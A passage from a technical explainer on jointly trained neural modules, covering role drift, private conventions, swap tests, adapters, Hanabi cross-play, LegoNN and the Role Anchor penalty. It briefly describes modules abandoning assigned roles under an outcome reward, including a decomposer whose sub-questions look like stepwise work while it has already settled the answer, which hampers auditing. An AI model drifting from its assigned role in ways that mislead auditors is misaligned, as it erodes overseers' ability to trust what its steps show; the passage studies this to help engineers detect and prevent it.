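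Some words took on new meanings. In one run, the first translator wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 cases where the reference said "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two. The second translator had learned to turn this "punk" into "Kind", the German for child. As with the two multipliers, the modules had developed a private convention that the final score did not penalize. A different English-to-German translator would presumably have translated "punk" literally.

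Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had met a similar problem in *Deal or No Deal?*, with agents that negotiated in English over books, hats and balls. When they updated both agents by reinforcement learning, the agents' messages diverged from human language. They therefore froze one agent and trained the other against it, and after every four reinforcement-learning updates they trained it to imitate human dialogues.

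This kept the messages close to English, but the trained agent still adapted to its frozen partner. It averaged 7.1 out of 10 against that partner, while a version that only imitated people averaged 5.4. Against real people, the trained agent scored 4.3 and the imitation-only version scored 4.7. One reason was that people tended to walk away when the agent repeated the same demand, a tactic that had worked on the frozen agent.

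### If the score rises, why mind?

Which module produces the answers matters most when the information will change, and may not matter to someone who only wants correct answers to today's questions. Suppose a reader's memory is right on 80% of questions and the retrieved passages are right on 70%. If a quarter of the facts change and someone updates the passages, memory falls to 60% while the passages stay at 70%. Cao and colleagues argue that their test with altered passages measures accuracy in this situation. But a reader that always follows its passages will also repeat their errors, so designers have to decide which source it should use when the two disagree. An outcome reward settles this by training the reader to favor whichever source is more accurate at the time.

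Auditing also becomes harder, because the decomposer's sub-questions and the solver's replies can look like a problem being solved in steps even if the decomposer settled the answer before the solver began. If the division of labor was meant to save money by having one large model plan and several cheap ones work in parallel, that saving disappears when the large model does the difficult work itself.

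But the designer may have divided the work badly. A solver with half a billion parameters may be too weak for its job, in which case the decomposer's drift is a sensible response to a poor design. Lee and colleagues also trained a single model to translate directly from French to German, which scored 30.7, well above the jointly trained pair. If nobody needs to read the English, the best solution is to remove that step.

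Drift doesn't reliably produce a better design, though. The ReMA team with seven-billion-parameter models had collapsed into something close to one agent. It averaged 52.0% over seven mathematics benchmarks, while a single agent trained by reinforcement learning averaged 55.1%. Engineers who find drift can therefore start by testing the dominant module on its own. If it does as well alone, they can remove the other one to save compute. If both modules are still needed but the new division of work is better than the original, they can rewrite the role descriptions to match it and check the modules against those.

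## Testing whether a jointly trained module can be replaced

A module can do its assigned job well and still work only with the module it was trained with. The role checks won't detect this, because each is run on a single trained system. A swap test replaces a module with another made for the same job and measures how much the system's performance drops.

### The protocol

For a system in which module A passes its output to module B, a full test has five steps:

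1. Train the whole system several times from different random seeds, with the same data, code and roles. Set aside any run that fails to reach a competent score, and report how many did.
2. Pair the A from each run with the B from every other run, without further training, and score all the pairs on the same test set.
3. Repeat the exchanges with a small adapter between A and B. Train only the adapter and keep both modules frozen.
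4. Replace the module with an upgraded version, and then with one that another team built for the same job.
5. Disable the module, for example by sending its partner a blank message, and use the resulting score as a floor.

The floor is necessary because a system may score well without the module. A system that answers yes/no questions gets about half of them right by guessing. If M is the average score of matched pairs, X the average of exchanged pairs and F the floor, then

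retained share = (X − F) / (M − F)

Suppose matched modules score 80, exchanged ones score 50, and the floor is 20. The retained share is (50 − 20)/(80 − 20), so the exchanged modules keep half of the gain over the floor. An engineer who ignored the floor might calculate 50/80 and conclude that they keep nearly two thirds.

An average can also hide very different pairs. These invented scores have the same averages of 80 and 50:

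| | B from run 1 | B from run 2 | B from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A from run 1 | 82 | 78 | 36 |
| A from run 2 | 76 | 80 | 38 |
| A from run 3 | 35 | 37 | 78 |

Modules from runs 1 and 2 are almost interchangeable, but pairing a module from run 3 with one from either of the other runs keeps only about a quarter of the gain. An engineer who had done only the first two runs would have wrongly concluded that the modules were replaceable.

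Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in agents that play a cooperative game called Yokai, as reported in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* Scores between independently trained agents tended to cluster around several values, so the researchers trained eight seeds for each version of their code. That takes a lot of computing time even for small networks. Each seed took up to nine hours on a graphics processor, and they trained 176.

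Weak runs also complicate the test. In one version, three of the eight seeds were noticeably worse than the rest, so 18 of the 28 possible pairs include at least one weak seed. Wolski and colleagues use each seed in only one pair, which keeps the pairs independent and the confidence intervals valid. They suggest that this also limits the influence of weak seeds, but a pair chosen this way is as likely to include one as a pair drawn at random from all 28. Comparing each exchanged pair's score with the matched scores of the two runs it came from helps more. This shows whether a module does badly even with its own partner, which means it is weak, or only with others, which means it is incompatible.

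### What an adapter can show

A module swapped between two training runs can fail because the runs encoded the same information differently, or because they divided the work among modules differently. A small adapter helps to distinguish these two causes.

In the two-multiplier example, A from run 1 combined with B from run 2 returns −12x instead of 6x. An adapter that multiplies by −½ corrects the output for every x, so the two runs differed only in their encoding.

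Now suppose the target is x². In run 1, A squares the number and B passes it on unchanged. In run 2, A passes the number on and B squares it. If an engineer combines A from run 2 with B from run 1, neither module does the squaring and the system returns x. No multiplier can repair this, because inputs of 3 and −3 both need an output of 9, while an adapter that multiplies by c would give 3c and −3c. (The opposite pairing squares twice and returns x⁴, which a multiplier can't repair either.)

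The adapter has to be too simple to do either module's job. If it could square numbers, it would fix the first of these pairs and make a missing computation look like a difference in encoding. For vectors, the usual choice is a linear map. For text, the adapter could be a fixed rule that renames or reorders fields, but another language model would be far too capable.

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) compares neural networks using model stitching, which connects the early layers of one frozen network to the later layers of another through a small trainable layer. The stitching penalty is the lowest error the combined network can reach by training that layer, minus the original error of the network that supplied the later layers.

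Bansal and colleagues use an adapter because connecting the networks directly can fail even when they differ only in the order of their neurons, while retraining all the later layers can give good results even on top of an untrained network. They checked the adapter by stitching an untrained network to a trained one. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the adapter wasn't making up for the untrained layers.

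A successful adapter doesn't prove that the two modules represent their inputs in the same way. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined small image networks at mismatched depths and sometimes got high accuracy, even when the sending layer was much deeper in its network than the receiving layer was in its own. They suspect that the adapter learns some other representation that happens to work. This may not matter to an engineer who only wants a replacement, but it makes the adapter test less reliable as a diagnosis.

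A failed replacement is also ambiguous, because the two runs may divide the work the same way but encode the same information differently. For example, if a module passes a distance in one run and its logarithm in another, a linear adapter can't convert one into the other.

| Direct exchange | Exchange with an adapter | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | The interface means the same thing in both runs |
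| Fails | Works, but not with an untrained module | The encoding differed |
| Fails | Fails | The division of work differed, or the adapter was too simple or badly fitted |

### Networks that exchange vectors

Separately trained image classifiers differ mostly in how they encode information. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights and could stitch them together at every layer with at most about 3% extra error. Networks trained with labels on ImageNet, a larger image collection, could also be stitched well to networks trained without them.

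Upgrading a module also worked. Early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network that had trained on only 10,000, and layers from a wider network improved a narrower one, though not the other way round. This is encouraging, since a better module could easily have learned features that the older network couldn't use. But each module here was just a few layers of a single classifier, which limits what it can do, so different training runs probably divide the work in the same way. Two large language models could divide a task in many more ways.

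*Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) applies a closer equivalent of the protocol to agents in a simulated racing game. It splits each trained agent into an encoder, which turns images into a vector, and a controller, which turns the vector into driving commands. The table shows average scores when the encoder and controller came from agents trained with different seeds but on the same background color.

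| Background | Direct exchange | With an adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 175 | 822 |
| Red | 43 | 807 |
| Blue | 11 | 814 |

They describe the scores with the adapter as comparable to those of the original agents. To fit the adapter, they showed both encoders matching scenes and calculated the linear map (plus a constant shift) that best turned one set of vectors into the other. The fitting did not use the game's score, so the adapter had no opportunity to learn to drive. Its success is therefore better evidence of a difference in encoding than the success of an adapter trained on the final task would be.

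The same method performed much worse in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. It beat direct exchange but fell well short of the original agents, mainly because some pairs failed badly. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that even a slight error in the map can send the craft off course and make it crash. If so, the adapter was too imprecise, and the failure is weak evidence about how the modules divided the work.

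Relative representations, introduced in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022), don't require fitting a new adapter for every pair. The message lists how similar the input is to each of a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors, measured by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If two encoders differ only by a rotation, they produce the same messages because rotation preserves angles. But stretching the vectors along one axis changes the angles, so the method doesn't remove every difference that a linear adapter could.

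*R3L* (2024) applied relative representations to the racing game. In Ricciardi and colleagues' comparison, it scored 781 when combining modules from different seeds on the green background, close to the adapter's 822. But with controllers trained to drive slowly, it scored 268 and the adapter scored 764. The controllers also have to learn from relative representations from the start, so the method doesn't work on systems already trained in the ordinary way.

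*R3L* also reports on agents trained with several background colors. These agents drove well on those colors, but their modules failed in every exchange. Varied training data can therefore make a system more robust without making its parts replaceable.

Replacement is easier when each module's output has a fixed meaning. In *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement*, Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues (2022) cut trained text-processing networks into pieces that each recognize one output class, such as verbs. They replaced pieces with ones from other networks, without retraining. Accuracy was 7.16% lower on average than for complete networks trained from scratch. The pieces work in parallel and don't pass messages along a chain, so the result is weak evidence about co-adaptation.

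### Partners that invent conventions

Some of the largest losses in swap tests come from Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they use a limited supply of hints to tell each other about colors and numbers. The best possible score is 25. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with each of several methods, varying the seed and the network's architecture. They then paired agents trained by the same method, a procedure called cross-play.

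| Training method | With its training partner | With the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| SAD, a strong existing method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The study doesn't include a floor, but Hanabi scores can't be negative, so a floor of zero gives the highest possible retained share. At most 11% of the gain therefore survived with plain SAD, and at most 92% with both additions. All four methods did almost equally well with their training partners, so an ordinary evaluation with those partners would not have distinguished them.

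The agents had invented private codes. One SAD agent hinted a particular color to tell its partner to discard the first card, but a partner from another run took the hint as an instruction to play the second card. The rules give no reason to prefer either code.

Other-Play prevents such codes by randomly relabelling the colors for each agent during training, so that no agent can rely on a color having a private meaning. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players separately choose one of ten levers and receive its reward only if their choices match. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and receive 1, but agents from different runs match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. Agents trained with Other-Play choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one an unfamiliar partner can identify.

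Other-Play doesn't remove every private code. Excluding the worst of the 12 SAD agents trained with Other-Play raised the cross-play average from 15.32 to 18.28, which implies that this agent averaged only about half a point with the others. The agents' scores with their training partners hardly varied, so this one wasn't simply a bad player.

Different architectures may partly explain the score of 2.52. Hu and colleagues mention an earlier agent that scored 23.99 with its own partner and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed. But they had chosen that agent for its high cross-play score, so it probably isn't typical.

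How well other seeds substitute for an independently built module seems to depend on how independent that module is. Wolski and colleagues changed details such as the learning-rate schedule and the number of layers while keeping Other-Play as the training method. After they discarded half of the 22 implementations for poor matched scores, agents from different implementations averaged 4.85 together in Yokai, compared with 4.89 for agents that differed only in seed. Other seeds may therefore be a good substitute when teams follow a common training recipe.

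Agents coordinate less well with partners trained by a different method. In the three-player version of Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with their training partners, 17.36 with agents from other runs, and 12.18 in teams with a bot trained to imitate human players. Some of the last drop may occur because the imitation bot is a weaker player, but we would need its matched score to tell. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) uses the same kind of bot and partners trained to follow distinct conventions, including one that almost always hints a card's number. Step 4 of the protocol could use a similar range of partners, because modules trained with the same recipe but different seeds may all share a habit that another supplier's module lacks.

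### AT-GRPO's exchange

The closest experiment on a language-model team comes from the study that introduced AT-GRPO. On Plan-Path, one model runs code to find a route across a grid and the other checks the result and gives the moves. Zhao and colleagues report these scores for teams of 1.7-billion-parameter models:

| Team | Routes solved |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 10% |
| Trained separately, then combined | 16% |
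| Trained jointly | 96% |
| Trained jointly, then each model moved to the other's role | 6% |

The fall from 96% to 6% occurred when Zhao and colleagues swapped the two models within one team, so the tool user had to check routes and the checker had to write code. The result shows that the models had specialized, as they conclude, but not that jointly trained modules can't be replaced. A same-role test would combine the tool user from one run with the checker from another, and their ablation doesn't include one.

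The 16% isn't the result of a swap test either, although it does show how much joint training contributed. Measured from the untrained team's score, separate training achieved only 7% of the joint gain. But a model trained alone has had no practice with any partner's messages, so it may lack a general skill, such as checking the output of another model's code, or knowledge of one particular partner's habits. If the missing skill is general, a tool user from another joint run would work well with the team, and only a same-role exchange can show whether it does.

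### Exchanging a retriever and its source

*Cross-Modal Retrieval Augmentation for Multi-Modal Classification* (Gur, Neverova and colleagues, 2021) compares two kinds of replacement in a system that answers questions about images. A retriever finds captions of similar images, and a reader uses them along with the image and question. The two never train jointly, but the reader trains after the retriever, so it can still adapt to it.

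In one kind of exchange, the researchers replaced only the caption collection and indexed the new one with the original retriever, as in the index replacements for RAG and Atlas. In the other, they also replaced the retriever. Replacing only the collection worked significantly better.

At least part of the loss came from the mismatch between the reader and the new retriever, rather than from the new retriever being poor. When the reader had trained with captions from COCO, a set of photographs with descriptions, replacing only the collection did about as well as training a new reader with the new retriever and collection. The new retriever was therefore adequate for a reader that had trained with it.

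Gur and colleagues suggest that the reader had learned the structure of the retriever's vector space. But the reader receives captions as text, so it can't depend on the vectors directly. It may have learned which kinds of caption its retriever tends to return, or how much to rely on them.

Their results also show that the choice of floor matters a great deal. The table gives accuracy for two readers, VisualBERT and ViLBERT, with COCO captions.

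| Condition | VisualBERT | ViLBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with captions | 68.98 | 69.07 |
| Trained with captions, tested without | 58.77 | 45.60 |
| Trained and tested without captions | 63.54 | 67.56 |

Disabling the retriever lowered ViLBERT's score by more than 23 points, but a ViLBERT trained without captions scored only 1.5 points below the full system. If a replacement retriever gave a score of 60, its retained share would be 61% with the disabled retriever as the floor, yet the system would do much worse than one trained without a retriever. The score with the module disabled is the right floor for measuring how much the system depends on that module. An engineer deciding whether to keep the module also needs the score of a system trained without it.

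### Language-model teams and driving stacks

No one seems to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 that swaps one part for another with the same role, either in a jointly trained language-model team or among the modules inside a driving stack, though such a test may exist under another name. The closest experiments exchange whole agents.

*Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) tests trained conversational agents with three partners: the model they started from, a model from another family, and a copy of themselves. The comparison shows how much an agent's performance depends on its partner, but the paper doesn't swap modules between jointly trained teams.

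In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), language models play Hanabi without joint training. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, while mixed teams scored in between. The models presumably share enough ordinary conventions from human text to understand each other's hints. We don't know whether those conventions would survive training on a team reward, and the "punk" translations are a reason to doubt that they would.

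*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trained five policies from different seeds and tested them driving together. They did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. But each policy was a complete driver, so the test shows that the cars can share a road, but doesn't show that one car's perception module would work with another car's planner.

A proper test on Plan-Path would take fairly little compute. Researchers could train the same team from five seeds, then pair each tool user with the checker from each of the other four runs. That would give 20 mixed teams without further training.

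## Keeping interfaces meaningful during joint training

A swap test can reveal a private convention only after training has produced it. To prevent such conventions, engineers can restrict what joint training may change. The strictest restriction is freezing a module, and one of the loosest is penalizing it for departing from its earlier behavior. Looser restrictions give weaker guarantees and don't always preserve more accuracy.

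### Freezing and alternating

Freezing module B settles what its inputs mean, because A can lower the loss only by sending messages that B already handles correctly. If we freeze B's weight at 3 in the two-multiplier example, every successful run ends with a = 2, so any of the resulting A modules works with that B. This benefit disappears if each run freezes a different B.

Training the modules in turn, each while the other is frozen, protects the interface much less, because the random starting value of b still decides the convention. Suppose one run starts with b = 2.24 and trains A first. A ends at about 2.68 and the loss is zero, so B does not change when its turn comes. In a second run, b starts at −5.92 and A ends at about −1.01. Both systems work, but A from the first run combined with B from the second multiplies by about −15.9.

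Freezing a module lowers accuracy more in some systems than in others. In *LegoSLM*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) connected a pretrained speech encoder, which turns audio into vectors, to a language model with two billion parameters. They measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. It was 5.2% when they trained everything together and rose only to 5.5% when they froze the encoder.

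Freezing did more harm in *Enforcing Encoder-Decoder Modularity in Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Dalmia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2019). A decoder is the module that writes the transcript from the encoder's output. Four decoder designs had word error rates of 8.3% to 9.9% when trained jointly with the encoder, but 9.5% to 17.3% when trained from scratch behind a frozen one. Dalmia and colleagues attribute the higher error rates to a loss of variety in the decoder's input. Engineers distort training recordings to make a system more robust, but a good encoder filters out the distortions, so the decoder receives nearly the same input each time.

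Freezing one module also leaves the other free to exploit patterns in the frozen module's behavior, as the negotiating agents did. And a frozen module can't improve, which limits systems such as Kimi K2.5, whose sub-agents are frozen.

### Labels on what the next module receives

A loss on labelled intermediate outputs lets both modules keep learning, but it protects the interface only if the next module receives the labelled output and nothing else. Dalmia and colleagues showed this in 2019 by training each speech recognizer design twice on telephone conversations, then swapping the encoders without further training.

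| What the decoder receives | Labelled loss on the encoder | Word error, original pairs | Word error, encoders exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors | No | 8.5%, 8.5% | 569.0%, 597.2% |
| Vectors | Yes | 7.8%, 7.9% | 850.5%, 747.4% |
| Probabilities of word pieces | Yes | 8.7%, 8.8% | 9.0%, 8.6% |
| The 20 likeliest word pieces, in order | Yes | 8.4%, 8.6% | 8.6%, 8.5% |
| Logarithms of the probabilities | Yes | 8.0%, 8.0% | 61.4%, 55.2% |

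Word error can exceed 100% because extra words count as mistakes, so the ordinary systems must have produced long runs of unwanted words after the exchange. In the second row, the encoder also learned to output a transcript, but the decoder still read the vectors. The transcript labels improved accuracy but did not make the components easier to replace. Waymo's structured outputs have the same weakness to the extent that its planner also reads learned vectors.

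The design in the third row works as follows:

1. For each short slice of audio, the encoder gives a probability to every entry in a fixed vocabulary of word pieces, plus a "blank".
2. A loss called connectionist temporal classification (CTC) compares these probabilities with the correct transcript.
3. The decoder has its own vector for each vocabulary entry and averages these vectors, weighted by the encoder's probabilities.
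4. The decoder writes the transcript, and training minimizes the sum of its loss and the CTC loss.

CTC is useful because a transcript gives the words but not their timing. The encoder could spell "at" over three slices as "a, a, t" or "a, t, t", or as "a" and "t" once each with a blank before, between or after them. CTC adds up the probabilities of all five sequences and takes the negative logarithm of the sum, so the encoder can use any timing that fits.

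In step 3, if the encoder gives "bat" a probability of 0.7 and "pat" 0.3, the decoder receives 0.7 × e(bat) + 0.3 × e(pat), where e is the decoder's vector for that entry. This average is differentiable, so the final loss can still train the encoder. The ranked list in the fourth row is not differentiable, so the encoder there learns only from its own labels. The fourth-row system still did as well as the third-row one, which suggests that the decoder's feedback added little to speech recognition.

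The last row shows that modules can be hard to exchange even when the interface between them looks readable. Entries with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001 both contribute almost nothing to a weighted average, but their logarithms are −6.9 and −11.5. Because the decoder received logarithms, it could detect differences among very unlikely entries. Dalmia and colleagues conclude that it came to rely on its own encoder's pattern of errors in those entries. This lowered the word error of matched pairs but made it hard to substitute other modules.

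### LegoNN

*LegoNN* (Dalmia, Okhonko and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to translation and tested training without the CTC loss. The decoder still received a probability for each entry in the same fixed vocabulary, but no labels specified what the encoder's probabilities should be.

| English to German | BLEU, original pair | BLEU, encoder exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| With the CTC loss | 29.2 | 28.7 |
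| Without it | 29.2 | 0.0 |

The exchanges succeeded when the designers combined a fixed vocabulary with labelled outputs and left no detailed side channel. A fixed vocabulary is not enough by itself because, without labels, the encoder could use the entry for "house" to mean anything its decoder would understand. A labelled output is not enough either if the decoder doesn't have to use it.

Dalmia and colleagues also exchanged modules with different architectures and added encoders that had never trained with a decoder. Performance barely changed when both modules came from trained LegoNN systems. It fell more with the separately trained encoders, especially in translation, but the ranked-list interface worked better with them than the weighted average did. Ordinary encoder-decoders failed completely in all of these tests.

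The modular design lowered the translation score by 0.8 BLEU (27.5 against 28.3 for the ordinary system, averaged over several test sets) and left speech recognition accuracy essentially unchanged. CTC assumes that the output follows the order of the input, which is true of speech and its transcript but not of English and German sentences. The translation encoder alone scored only 18.5 BLEU, so the decoder had a lot to correct.

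In exchange, modules became reusable across tasks. A German-English translator's decoder scored 35.0 BLEU with a Romanian-English encoder, while a system trained entirely on Romanian-English data scored 34.0. The German system had learned from 7.4 million sentence pairs and the Romanian one from 610,000, so the better decoder more than made up for the mismatch with the encoder. Another German-English decoder worked with a speech encoder and matched the 18.4% word error rate of a purpose-built recognizer. This required a component that adjusts the length of the encoder's output, because a spoken sentence takes more time steps than a written one.

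One speech recognizer combined modules from three separate systems. The first module identified speech sounds, the second turned sounds into word pieces, and the third was the translator's decoder. The recognizer's word error was 19.0% as assembled and 14.8% after the whole system was trained further. Such training could create new private conventions between modules if engineers dropped the labelled losses, so they should repeat the swap test afterwards.

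A vocabulary can still discard information that the next module needs. In *LegoSLM*, Ma and colleagues compared several interfaces between the frozen speech encoder and the language model:

| What the language model receives | Word error |
|---|---|
| The encoder's best transcript | 8.9% |
| Its ten best transcripts | 7.8% |
| Probabilities of word pieces | 5.6% |
| Vectors | 5.5% |

Passing probabilities recovered almost all of the accuracy that plain text lost. Reaching a word error of 5.6% required reducing the weight of the blank, which otherwise dominated the average and raised the error to 6.1%. The remaining gap between probabilities and vectors was larger for languages with little training data, such as Polish (12.7% against 11.7%). Word pieces don't convey tone of voice, so this interface would suit a transcriber better than a module that has to recognize anger.

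### Practice with many partners

When nobody can label the messages, engineers can train a module with partners that follow different conventions. Strouse, McKee and colleagues did this in a simulated kitchen where two cooks prepare and deliver soup, and called the method fictitious co-play (*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, 2021).

Each of 32 agents first trained with a copy of itself, starting from a different random seed. Three versions of each agent were saved: untrained, halfway to its final reward, and fully trained. A new agent then trained with all 96 frozen versions. Because these partners couldn't adapt, the new agent had to learn to adapt to them.

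The table shows average deliveries per episode with unfamiliar partners.

| Versions used as training partners | With an imitation of human players | With other trained agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained only, varied architectures | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| All three versions | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| All three versions, varied architectures | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

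Using agents that differed only in their random seeds gave poor results. Adding less skilled versions of them more than doubled the deliveries with a model that imitated human players. These saved versions required no extra training, but the 32 original agents had to be trained. In a study with 114 people, participants preferred the new agent to one trained with a model of human play, and the new agent also scored higher.

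The result depends on which partners are in the pool. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) replaces a fixed pool with a model that generates new partners, which improved scores with real people. But when the data for that model contained no strategies involving tomatoes, the resulting agent learned none and cooperated poorly with people.

Partner training makes a module tolerant of several conventions but doesn't give the messages a fixed meaning. The module also needs some way to recognize which convention its partner uses. Suppose multiplier B trains with both of the earlier A modules, one of which sends 2x and the other −x. If B has a single weight and can't tell them apart, the squared error is lowest at b = 1.2. The system then returns 2.4x with one partner and −1.2x with the other, and neither is close to the target of 6x. A cook can watch its partner for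 a while and adjust, but a module that receives one short message may not be able to.

### Staying compatible with an old partner

Often engineers need a new encoder to be compatible with only one module, the one already in use. They can freeze that module and train the encoder to lower both the module's loss and the loss on the encoder's own task. They can also penalize the distance between the old and new encoders' vectors for the same input.

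RAG does something similar when it trains its query encoder against frozen document vectors. But the old vectors may not capture distinctions that the new encoder has learned. If a car's old encoder gave cyclists and pedestrians the same vector, a new one can distinguish them only by producing vectors that differ from those the old planner was built to use. A strong compatibility penalty therefore helps the old system keep working but limits how much the new encoder can improve.

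A labelled vocabulary avoids some of this conflict because the new encoder has to match the labels instead of the old encoder's particular outputs. Dalmia and colleagues put an encoder that had trained for longer into four existing recognizers, without retraining the decoders. On one set of calls, word error fell by 0.2 to 1.0 points in all four. On the other set, it rose by up to 0.4 points in three. In two of those three, the new encoder was more accurate by itself, so a more accurate compatible encoder doesn't guarantee a more accurate system. Ma and colleagues report that their language model could also accept a different speech encoder without retraining if the encoder used the same vocabulary, whereas the version that took vectors as input could not.

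### Whether local rewards protect a module's job

Unlike these methods, *Optimas* directly rewards each module for its own work. Its local rewards predict how much each output will help the final result. A single language model, with a separate final layer for each module, scores all the outputs. Wu and colleagues call a local reward aligned if choosing the output with the higher score never lowers the expected final result.

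The learned rewards ranked 78.0% of output pairs correctly on average, ranging from 65% in a medical system to 91% in a programming one. GPT-4o, prompted with 20 examples, got 49.5%, no better than guessing. When different rewards were used to improve the same module, those that ranked outputs more accurately generally led to better systems.

| Task | Unoptimized system | Best other optimizer | Optimas |
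|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| HotpotQA | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Programming | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

The average gain of 11.92% is relative, not a difference in percentage points. It is also slightly too high, because for product recommendation and programming Wu and colleagues didn't compare Optimas with the strongest alternative in their own results. Using the strongest alternative for every task gives about 10.6%. Only the recommendation system had modules with trainable weights, and its three-point gain over the unoptimized system amounts to three of 99 test cases. In the other systems, Optimas changed only prompts, settings and choices of model, so the results provide little evidence about jointly trained weights.

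The theory behind the method shows why such rewards don't preserve a module's job. Wu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the ideal local reward is proportional to the expected final reward, regardless of which module was supposed to do the work. In the earlier example of a decomposer with a weak solver, filling in the first answer raised the system's accuracy from 16% to 40%. An accurate local reward would therefore be higher for filling it in, which would encourage role drift.

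In one of their examples, the final metric on HotpotQA was F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer and penalizes extra words. The local reward for the answer-writing module so came to favor short outputs, and the optimized prompt then included an instruction to be brief. This was harmless, but a harmful quirk of the metric would have affected the module just as easily. One advantage of a local reward is that engineers can vary the module's output to see what the reward favors before they train on it.

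Wu and colleagues also keep each update small, but drift can still build up because each update starts from the module produced by the previous one. A reward can preserve a module's role only if it measures how well the module performs that role. AT-GRPO, for example, rewards the tester for tests that a correct program passes.

### Role Anchor

For many roles, nobody has a good measure of the job. Cao and colleagues therefore use the effect of the role prompt as a substitute in a method called Role Anchor. They compare the module's predictions under its role prompt with those under a neutral prompt, which describes the task without the restrictions of the role. For a possible next token v after the text h, the role prompt's effect is

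u(h, v) = ln p(v | h, role prompt) − ln p(v | h, neutral prompt)

A positive value means that the role prompt makes the token more likely. They calculate u for the five likeliest tokens and subtract the average, giving ū. The subtraction removes any shift that affects all five equally, since such a shift doesn't change which tokens the role favors. The penalty is then

L = average of (ū now − ū before reinforcement learning)²

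taken over the five tokens and all positions in the text. Training maximizes the expected final reward minus λ times the sum of these penalties over the modules, where λ sets the strength of the anchor.

Suppose the decomposer can refer to an earlier answer as either "#1" or "Pecos County", and that each is a single token. Before reinforcement learning, their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 under the role prompt and 0.5 each under the neutral one, so the values of ū are +0.69 and −0.69. If training makes both probabilities 0.5 under the role prompt too, the role prompt no longer affects the choice. Both values of ū become zero, and the penalty is 0.69², or 0.48.

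The results for the two systems were very different:

| System | Measure | Without the anchor | With the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Accuracy | 0.447 | 0.380 |
| Reader | Follows altered evidence | 0.589 | 0.869 |
| Decomposer | Accuracy | 0.550 | 0.297 |
| Decomposer | Sub-questions that contain an answer | 0.596 | 0.143 |

The reader's evidence-following rose to 0.87, but accuracy fell by 0.067. That may be worthwhile for a system whose documents change often. With the decomposer, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 0.310 without the anchor but by only 0.057 with it. Cao and colleagues calculated the percentage of the gain that disappeared for each seed and report an average of 86%, with a spread of 19 percentage points between seeds. The average gains imply a loss of 82%.

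Cao and colleagues interpret the gain lost with the anchor as the part that depended on breaking the role. This loss is better treated as an upper estimate of that part, because the anchor may also have blocked legitimate learning. The decomposer's weight updates pointed in fairly consistent directions without the anchor but in almost unrelated ones with it. They take this as a sign that the anchor steers training away from drift, but it would also fit a module that was no longer learning much.

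Run-to-run variation also makes the smaller effects uncertain. In tests of different values of λ, the strongest anchor gave the decomposer an accuracy of 0.35, while the same strength gave 0.297 in the main experiment. That difference is almost as large as the entire remaining gain. An unusually poor baseline may explain why a weak anchor seemed to improve the reader's accuracy from 0.34 to 0.41 in the same tests, since the reader reached 0.447 without an anchor in the main experiment.

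A low penalty also doesn't prove that a module has kept its role. Suppose training changes the neutral prompt's probabilities to 0.2 for "#1" and 0.8 for "Pecos County", and the role prompt's probabilities to 0.5 each. The role prompt still multiplies the odds of "#1" by four, so the penalty is zero, yet the decomposer now writes the answer half the time instead of a fifth of the time. This didn't happen in the experiments, where the share of sub-questions that contained answers stayed near its original level.

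Before training, Cao and colleagues checked that the base model behaved more faithfully with the role prompt than with the neutral one. This matters because the anchor has little to preserve if the prompt has little effect. The difference was modest for the decomposer, which put answers in 13% of sub-questions with the role prompt and 21% without it.

Role Anchor lengthened training by about a fifth. It needs a frozen copy of the original module, trainable weights and token probabilities under both prompts, so it doesn't work for a keyword retriever or a closed model behind an API. The experiments compare it only with training that has no anchor. A simpler penalty, which keeps the module's predictions under the role prompt close to their original values, might have worked as well. The experiments also don't include a swap test, so a module that keeps its role might still depend on quirks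 of the module it was trained with.

### Matching the technique to the need

| Need | Technique | Main cost or remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one approved module unchanged | Freeze it and use the same copy in every run | It can't improve, and its partner may exploit its habits |
| Train two modules with less computation at a time | Alternate between them | Each run may still develop its own convention |
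| Find faults in a system that passes vectors | Labelled loss on an extra output | The modules remain hard to replace |
| Exchange modules between runs or teams | Labelled loss on a fixed vocabulary, with no other channel | Requires labels and loses whatever the vocabulary can't express |
| Work with unfamiliar partners | Train with frozen partners that vary in convention and skill | Many training runs, and the module must be able to recognize the convention |
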